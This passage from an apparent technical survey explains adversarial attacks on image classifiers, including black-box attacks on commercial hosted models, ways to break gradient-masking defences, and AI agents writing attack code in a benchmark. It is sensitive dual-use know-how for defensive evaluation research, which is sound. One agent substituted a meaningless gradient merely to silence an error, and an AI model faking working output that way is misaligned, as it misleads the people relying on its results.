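In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to some other class *t*, then labelled the image *t*. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with errors such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. When *t* was chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. A network trained on the original data reached 95.3%.

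Traces of the visible, robust features might have leaked into the random labels, and Gabriel Goh found a small amount of such leakage. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem in a stricter version of the experiment. They gave all images of one class the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible content would produce wrong answers at test time. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the stricter version.

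They also built the reverse kind of dataset, keeping only the features that a hardened network relied on. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with some robustness to attack, while training on images built the same way from an ordinary network's features produced almost none. The account also explains transfer, because separate networks trained on similar data would learn the same faint features. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

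This account is compatible with Goodfellow's. Linearity explains how tiny changes add up, and non-robust features explain why a network gives weight to such faint patterns. It is less clear what those patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of features people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful they are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from a truly useful feature alone.

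Non-robust features do not explain every case either. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer and could not be used to teach a new network to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights, and separates them from examples that exploit real patterns in the data. PGD and the other attacks described here cannot distinguish between the two kinds, because following the gradient can lead to either.

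## Attacking a model whose gradients are hidden

Companies that sell predictions over the internet usually keep the weights private, so an attacker cannot compute the input gradient. The attacker can instead train their own model, attack it, and rely on the result transferring to the target. Or they can send the target many slightly different inputs and use its answers to work out how to change the input.

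### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the predicted label and has no large collection of labelled data. This attacker trains a local model, the substitute, on labels that the target supplies:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of each input.
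3. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
4. Make one new input from each existing one, and return to step 2 with the enlarged set.
5. After a few rounds, compute adversarial examples on the substitute and submit them to the target.

Step 4 is Jacobian-based data augmentation:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big)$$

*O*(*x*) is the label the target gave, *F* with the subscript *O*(*x*) is the substitute's output for that class, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The gradient is one row of the substitute's Jacobian. Suppose the target puts the four-feature input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) in class 1, and the substitute's weights have the same signs as before. The new input is then (0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4). If the target's label for it differs from the substitute's prediction, the next round of training corrects the substitute there. Papernot and colleagues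 also tried choosing new inputs with random noise, but those substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble real inputs.

The set doubles every round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To limit this growth, the attacker can extend only a random selection of inputs after the first few rounds. With 400 new inputs a round from the fourth round on, ten rounds take 3,600 queries. The attacker can also reverse the sign of λ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range. With this change, a substitute agreed with a neural-network target on 89% of test digits, up from 78%.

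### Tests on hosted models

MetaMind, Amazon and Google offered services that trained a classifier on a customer's data and let the customer query the classifier. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST digits to each service without being told how it built its model. They attacked their substitute models with FGSM at an ε of 0.3 and submitted the altered digits to the hosted models.

MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial digits when the substitute's training set started as 150 MNIST test images and grew to 9,600 through six doublings. To rule out help from the similarity between MNIST's training and test sets, the researchers also trained a substitute starting from 100 digits they had drawn with a laptop trackpad. That substitute classified only 67% of MNIST digits correctly, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples.

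The table gives the error rates of the Amazon and Google models for two kinds of substitute. The attacks with 2,000 queries used both refinements.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

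Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a logistic regression, which helps explain why a logistic substitute did so well after 800 queries. These rates include digits that the models got wrong without any attack, about 8% for Amazon and Google and 5% for MetaMind. The digits are also an easy case. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google's Prediction service was meant for customers' own data. Google's Cloud Vision service, which that paper attacked using queries, runs a ready-made model trained on a large amount of Google's data.

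Larger images need more queries. To attack a local model that recognised traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues started from 500 or 1,000 images, which become 32,000 or 64,000 after six rounds. Between 64% and 69% of the adversarial signs transferred at an ε of 0.3. The least accurate substitute did as well as the others or better, so an attacker doesn't need a particularly good one.

The substitute's design appears to matter at a fixed budget in their results on digits, although they concluded that it has little effect. With ε at 0.4, examples made on a substitute with the target's design transferred 76% of the time. The rate was 43% to 54% for three designs that lacked convolutional layers, the layers that scan an image with small filters. The gap narrowed at larger budgets.

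### Which kinds of model share adversarial examples

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured transfer between five kinds of classifier on MNIST: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines (SVMs), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. SVMs place a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Decision trees apply a series of tests to single pixels, and nearest-neighbour classifiers assign the label of the most similar training image.

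They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits and tested whether adversarial examples made for one model fooled the others of its kind. Logistic regressions misclassified more than 94% of one another's adversarial examples, and neural networks at least 49%. Models of the other three kinds were less vulnerable to examples made for their own kind.

They then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training digits, and added an ensemble that took a majority vote of the five. Some of the results were:

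| Examples computed on | Model tested | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SVM | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Vote of all five | 44.14% |
| Each kind in turn | Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Each kind in turn | Neural network | 0.82% to 38.27% |

The neural network was the hardest to fool and the decision tree the easiest. The experiment was not a fair test of decision trees as a source of adversarial examples, because the attack on a tree changes only the few pixels needed to reach a different answer. Its average change was 1.05% by the L1 norm, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on the neural network, logistic regression and SVM.

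Adversarial perturbations transfer poorly from SVMs to neural networks. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018), perturbations computed on SVMs fooled neural networks only slightly more often than random ones, while perturbations computed on neural networks did much better than random ones against SVMs. SVMs also made poor substitutes in the study by Papernot and colleagues, where they matched only 12% of a neural network's labels, barely better than guessing among ten digits. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the target is should therefore start with a neural network or a logistic regression.

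### Why examples transfer

For linear models, transfer depends on how well the signs of the local model's weights match the target's. Suppose the four-feature classifier is the hidden target, with weights of size 1, 2, 0.5 and 1.5 and a logit of 0.85. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can lower the logit by 5ε. If the local model has the wrong sign for a feature, the attack's change to that feature raises the logit instead. With only the second sign wrong, the logit falls by (1 − 2 + 0.5 + 1.5)ε = ε. At ε = 0.2, the white-box attack lowers the logit by 1, enough to make it negative, but the transferred attack lowers it by only 0.2.

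With many features of equal weight, a local model that gets 60% of the signs right produces only 20% of the white-box fall (60% minus 40%), so the attacker needs five times the budget to match it. If only half of the signs are right, the example does not transfer.

Papernot and colleagues checked whether real networks agree in this way by comparing the signs of a substitute's input gradients with those of the target's across many digit images. A chi-square test, which measures departure from independence, gave scores between 61,403 and 88,813 for their substitutes, compared with 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most on the central pixels, where the digit is. The score predicts transfer poorly, since adversarial examples from the substitute with the lowest score transferred best.

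It is less settled why separately trained networks should agree. One possible reason is that they share the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues described. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They found that the adversarial directions around an input span a continuous region of about 25 dimensions, and that larger regions are more likely to overlap between models.

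How well an attack transfers also depends on each model separately. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) identifies the target's own vulnerability and the local model's complexity as the main factors. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) expresses these as the size of the target's input gradient and the variability of the local model's loss. Both make sense in the linear picture, because a large gradient means that even a partly wrong direction changes the target's output a lot, and an erratic loss produces directions specific to the local model.

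Attacking several local models at once removes some of these peculiarities. The attacker adds up their losses and follows the gradient of the total:

$$L_{\text{total}}(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k L_k(x,y)$$

The constants *a* set how much each of the *K* models counts. In the four-feature example, suppose three local models each have one wrong sign, on the first, second and fourth features. At a budget of 0.2, examples from the three models lower the target's logit by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and all fail. If the models' weights are similar, the two correct models outweigh the wrong one on every feature where they differ. The combined attack then lowers the logit by the full 1.0 and succeeds. This works only if the models make different mistakes, so copies of one design trained on the same data may add little. Yanpei Liu and colleagues showed that examples computed on an ensemble of deep networks can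 fool a network outside it.

Setting a large κ in the Carlini–Wagner loss can also improve transfer, because it makes the local model misclassify the example with high confidence. An example that only just crosses the local model's boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's. Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large image networks, but targeted ones rarely kept the label the attacker had chosen. With only two classes, as in malware detection, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong label.

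### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can measure its gradient directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this with finite differences:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

The vector *e* with subscript *i* changes only feature *i*, *h* is a small step, and *f* is the quantity the attacker wants to lower. For an untargeted attack, *f* is the log probability of the correct class minus the highest log probability among the other classes. With two classes, *f* equals the logit. In the four-feature example, *f* is 0.95 when the first feature is raised by 0.1 and 0.75 when it is lowered by 0.1. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives 1, which is the first weight.

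Those two queries cover only one of the four features, so the whole gradient takes eight. Reusing the unaltered input's score would reduce the total to five, but on a curved function the error would then shrink in proportion to *h* instead of *h*². A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a full gradient takes 536,406 queries for each step of an attack, which may need hundreds of steps.

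Chen and colleagues therefore updated 128 randomly chosen values at a time, which takes 256 queries. They also searched for a small 32-by-32-by-3 pattern of changes and stretched it to the size of the image. The pattern has 3,072 values, so its full gradient takes only 6,144 queries. If the search stalled, they enlarged the pattern and concentrated on regions that had already changed a lot. They report results about as good as those of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also matched white-box success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by estimating gradients, and the method worked on commercial classifiers hosted by Clarifai.

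Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes every feature at once. The CleverHans report by Papernot and colleagues credits its use in this setting to Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, and describes it as taking finite differences in random directions. In the usual form, the attacker draws a vector *v* of random +1s and −1s and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{f(x+cv)-f(x-cv)}{2c}\,v$$

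where *c* is a small step. If *v* is (1, −1, 1, −1) in the four-feature example, the estimate is (2, −2, 2, −2), which has three of the four signs right. A step based on it lowers the logit by 2ε, compared with 5ε for the full gradient, but it takes two queries instead of eight.

The saving in queries grows with the size of the input. For a linear model with 268,203 equal-sized weights, a step based on one pair of queries produces on average about 1/650 of the fall from a full-gradient step, using 1/268,203 of the queries. Attackers average many random directions to reduce the noise. A run of 100 steps with 128 directions each would take 25,600 queries for any image size, though larger images may need more directions or steps for the attack to succeed.

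### Following the boundary with labels alone

Neither method works directly if the target returns only a label, since a tiny change to the input almost never changes the label. But a tiny change can change the label right at the decision boundary, and *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) relies on this.

The attacker starts with an input that the target already gets wrong, such as the original image blended with enough noise. A binary search along the line between that input and the original finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary. The attacker then queries *B* random points close by and estimates the gradient direction from their labels:

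$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,u_b$$

Each *u* is a random direction, and φ is +1 if the target gets the point in that direction wrong and −1 if it gets it right. Subtracting the average, φ̄, reduces the noise caused by the current point never being exactly on the boundary. The attacker steps in the estimated direction, halving the step until the target gets the resulting input wrong, and then runs another binary search back towards the original. Each round should end with a smaller change to the image.

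The number of nearby points starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so 1,000 queries are enough for only about five rounds. The table gives the median L2 change for a ResNet trained on each dataset.

| Dataset and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
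| ImageNet, any wrong class | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A change of 9.75 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture is about 6 brightness levels out of 255 per value, and 0.84 is about half a level. A change of 71.99 is about 47 levels, which is easy to see. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method that discards the information from unsuccessful random changes, needed a change of 36.86 to produce any wrong class.

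Chen and colleagues say that the untargeted ImageNet attack matches white-box methods after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. But they compare it with a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which has a harder goal and needed an average change of 0.96. When Carlini and Wagner aimed for the easiest class on a different ImageNet network, their average change was 0.32. An attacker who sees only labels therefore probably still has to change the image more than a white-box attacker does, even after 20,000 queries.

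### Choosing a route

The choice of attack depends on the number of inputs as much as on the query limit. An attacker trains a substitute once and can reuse it, so the 800 queries to Amazon's model were enough to attack 10,000 digits. HopSkipJump, at 1,000 queries per digit, would have needed ten million. For a handful of images, a direct attack like HopSkipJump may need fewer queries, and it does not depend on adversarial examples transferring from a substitute. It is also the better choice for a targeted attack on a model with many classes, if the limit allows thousands of queries per image.

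If the target returns probabilities, SPSA or finite differences over a reduced pattern can use information that HopSkipJump does not use. Another option is Square Attack, which searches at random within an L-infinity budget without estimating a gradient. With only labels and about 1,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump found misclassified versions of around 70% of CIFAR-10 images within 8 brightness levels of the originals. On ImageNet, it did so for about half of the images within 16 levels.

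Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes, and estimating one full finite-difference gradient of a 299-by-299 image takes five hours. A service may also block a user who sends many near-identical images. An attacker who cannot query the target at all must rely on adversarial examples transferred from local models, preferably several different ones.

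Published transfer rates are weak predictors of success on a new target. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, note that researchers had tested most methods only between convolutional networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of works and found common problems that could make comparisons between attacks unfair, so they propose a shared benchmark. A tester who is allowed even a few dozen queries can measure which local model's examples transfer best to the target.

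Transfer can also succeed where a white-box attack fails. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of minimising cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy under PGD was 56%, compared with 5% after ordinary training, because its gradients were small and unstable. But adversarial examples computed on ordinarily trained networks substantially reduced the reward-trained networks' accuracy. The ordinarily trained networks shared the targets' design and training data, which favours the attacker.

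Papernot and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2016, with a network trained on digits altered by up to 0.15. FGSM at 0.3 fooled the network 10% of the time using its own gradients and 39% of the time using a substitute's. When the training used changes of 0.3, the substitute's examples succeeded only 1.3% of the time. A tester who has the weights should therefore still try examples from an ordinary local model before reporting that a network is robust.

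## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

When an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples that exist. The robust accuracy looks the same either way. Many published defences have lost most of their apparent robustness under more careful attacks, and one of the best known is a defence Papernot helped to invent.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small network to copy a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, instead trained a second network of the same size, hoping that it would be harder to attack. Their method adds a temperature *T* to the softmax function:

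$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at *T* = 1, but 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29 at *T* = 10. The defender takes four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities in place of the labels.
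4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

The probabilities hold more information than a label. For example, a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected the output of a network trained on such probabilities to vary more smoothly around each image. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every derivative of the output smaller. They assumed the weights would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but called this an intuition that needed more analysis.

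The defence was tested with the saliency-map attack, which was allowed to change at most 112 features. The table gives the attack's success rate over 900 targeted attempts on each dataset.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, but the gradients shrank. At a temperature of 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. In hindsight this was a bad sign, because the experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸. Many of those gradients were probably the result of rounding.

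In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM. Carlini and Wagner broke it the same month in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They pointed out that a network trained at a temperature of 100 has its logits divided by 100, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. The logits stay large when the temperature returns to 1, which causes the saturation described earlier.

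Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again when computing the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, the saliency-map attack reached the target class in 96.4% of attempts on the distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded only 86% of the time on an ordinary network, but they had tuned it for the distilled one.

The margin-loss attacks that Carlini and Wagner published the next month succeeded every time on distilled networks. The distillation temperature had no effect on the average distance to an adversarial example (a correlation of −0.05). They concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average L2 change needed to fool the network rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with distillation. But a change of 0.60, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel value by less than three levels out of 255.

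They also broke the defence without using its gradients. Adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence transferred to the distilled network nearly every time. Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make FGSM work, a result that remained unexplained. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a variant.

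### Three ways to hide a gradient

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer guide an attack although adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly, using the perturbation budgets the designers had chosen. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three forms of masking.

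A defence has shattered gradients if it includes a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. Suppose the four-feature classifier first rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the classifier forwards but leave it out when computing the gradient. The gradient then has the same signs as on the undefended classifier, and an FGSM step of 0.2 succeeds as it did there.

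Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For other steps without usable gradients, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that gives similar outputs, but only when computing the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in the forward pass too, the attack worked much less well or not at all.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the input or the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next, so the attacker averages over several draws:

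$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here each *t* is one random transformation of the input. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that switched off neurons at random. EOT also reduced accuracy to zero for a defence that randomly resized and padded each image, although its designers had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible".

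Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence puts the image through a long series of computations, for example to clean it up before classification. A hundred steps that each multiply the gradient by 0.8 shrink it to about two ten-billionths of its original size. The attacker can avoid this by writing the image as *x* = *h*(*z*), where *h* is a differentiable function that produces only images the cleaning process leaves unchanged, and searching over *z*. The attacker can then skip the cleaning and take the gradient through *h* and the classifier.

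The table compares some of the designers' own results with those of Athalye and colleagues. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one. BPDA broke PixelDefend without a change of variable.

| Defence | Form of masking | Designers' robust accuracy | Under the new attack |
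|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, trained on adversarial examples | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with a similar one from a generative network, was the only defence that was just partly broken. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these digits unchanged, so it would fail completely. The real version only approximates the closest match, which disrupted the attack. BPDA then succeeded only 45% of the time.

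### Warning signs in published results

A reader can often spot gradient masking from the numbers in a paper. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- One step does better than many. An iterative attack should be stronger than FGSM, so if it does worse, the search has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack. Transferred examples cut the accuracy of the thermometer network to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
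- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. Such an attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. A gradient that works should do better than trying 100,000 random points within the budget.
- A larger budget doesn't increase success. It includes every change that the smaller budget allowed.

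The signs of a failed attack can be misread. A defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy with ten equally common classes should be no more than 10%. The designers had cited the same results as evidence that the defence was not masking gradients, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

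Random search can also succeed because the classifier is unreliable even without an attack. One defence with internal randomness gave a wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time when the same unaltered image was submitted repeatedly. Trying a few thousand random changes brought its accuracy on digits below 50%.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend running several attacks and counting the model as robust on an image only if every attack fails. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero. They warn that their five signs may not catch every case of masking, so a model that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients.

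### Thirteen defences with their own adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. By 2020, nearly every new defence came with results from one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from major conferences and circumvented all of them without new techniques. The defences' designers had often reused an adaptive attack written for a different defence, or had not run a suitable attack for long enough.

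The original evaluation of an ensemble defence, for example, ran PGD for ten steps of ε/10. Those steps total ε, but an attack from a random start may need to move 2ε. Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that PGD from a random start did worse than the same attack started from the original image, which suggested that the runs had not converged.

Another defence, *k*-winners-take-all, deliberately made gradients useless. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump. Its designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, or 50.0% when they also trained it on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues reduced these to 0% and 0.16% respectively by averaging over 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps, about two million evaluations per image. A test limited to a few thousand evaluations would have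 missed this. Athalye and colleagues argue that such limits are not meaningful, because making an attack slower does not make a model more robust.

In other cases the attack optimised the wrong objective. One defence detected adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and measuring how much the logits changed. It could recognise both PGD's unusually confident mistakes and the Carlini–Wagner attack's inputs, which lie so close to the boundary that noise often changes the answer. The reported detection rate was 71.4%, and the results showed no obvious warning signs.

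Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image *x*ₜ from another class and looked for an altered input *x′* with the same logits:

$$\text{minimise}\;\;\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The attackers first looked for a consistent loss, meaning one where a better score always makes for a stronger attack. Cross-entropy isn't consistent here, because raising it makes the input easier to detect. Their attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the resulting inputs. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

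A more direct attack was enough to break some defences. The error-correcting defence combined several networks through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and using the margin loss cut its accuracy under attack from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting every wrong class, with five restarts each, reduced it to below 5%.

One defence compressed each image before classifying it, to protect against attacks that change only a few pixels. Its designers had tested it only with adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the gradient computation, which was easy because every step was already differentiable. Their attack then changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed without the defence.

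Language-model defences have had similar problems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks bypassed twelve of them, most with a success rate above 90%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up much better. The defender attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights until it classifies the altered inputs correctly. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, the weights *w* solve

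$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y;w)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on that loss. The defender can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with PGD.

Athalye and colleagues found no sign that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training masks gradients. They measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, close to the 45.8% originally reported, so a determined outside test did not overturn the original claim. Later variants of adversarial training have done considerably better.

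Making a model robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of them correctly, while an ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues trained reached 95%. The earlier example with one strong feature and one faint but equally informative feature shows how this can happen. An ordinary classifier uses both and is right 92% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 46% if an attacker can move each feature by 0.04.

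That budget is large enough to reverse the faint feature's average, so adversarial training gives that feature no weight, even though it carries real information about the class. The resulting classifier is right 84% of the time on unaltered inputs and 81% under attack.

Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation. If the inner attack takes seven steps, each weight update needs seven extra gradient computations, which makes it about eight times the usual work. Athalye and colleagues report that earlier researchers had found the method difficult to apply at ImageNet scale, and that training only on L-infinity attacks gives limited protection against attacks in other norms.

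The attack used in training has to be strong, or the model learns to resist only a weak one. Thermometer encoding and *k*-winners-take-all both did worse when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training does alone. In both cases, the defence obstructed the attacks used in training. A tester should therefore compare any such combination with plain adversarial training at the same budget.

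### What a certificate proves

An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, while a certified defence gives a lower limit, because it comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's answer to a particular input. Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their study of ICLR 2018 papers because they came with such proofs.

Randomized smoothing is a widely used certified defence that works with large networks. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability *p* > ½ under noise of standard deviation σ, no L2 change shorter than

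$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An attacker who moves the input by a distance *r* shifts the cloud of noisy copies by *r*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, where a flat boundary separates the classes, the winning answer's probability falls to one half exactly when *r* reaches the certified radius.

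The four-feature classifier has a flat boundary, so the formula gives the exact distance to it. With σ at 0.25, and ignoring the limits on feature values, the classifier assigns 89% of the noisy copies to class 1. The certified radius is 0.25 × 1.24 = 0.31, the same as the L2 distance that DeepFool found. For a deep network, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

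The proof covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It shows that the answer is stable, but that answer may still be wrong, so certified accuracy should count only inputs that the model also classifies correctly. The defender estimates *p* from a finite sample, often thousands of copies, which leaves a small, stated chance that the certificate is invalid. More noise can give a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

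A guarantee in one norm may also be weak in another. With σ at 0.25 and *p* at 0.99, the L2 radius is 0.58. On a CIFAR-10 image, that rules out successful L-infinity attacks only up to about 2.7 brightness levels, while the usual budget is 8.

### Letting AI agents attack the defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be tailored to its defence. AI agents have since done some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that write and run their own attack code against published image defences.

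The preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describes the set-up. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course, which are rewritten to be easy to analyse. Each agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on the originals. The final 2025 results were:

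| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. Results on simplified code were therefore a poor guide to performance on real code.

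In the preprint, an earlier agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 research defences running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22 of them. FGSM worked on 13, and the full iterative attack broke 11. In one case the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which avoided an error message but gave the attack no useful direction. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Much of the difficulty was in getting old research code to work, but the agents also failed to find the remedy when the gradients were masked.

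These scores measure the agents better than they measure the defences. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or run them with poor settings, so a break in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence was weak. A defence that survives one agent might still be broken by another.

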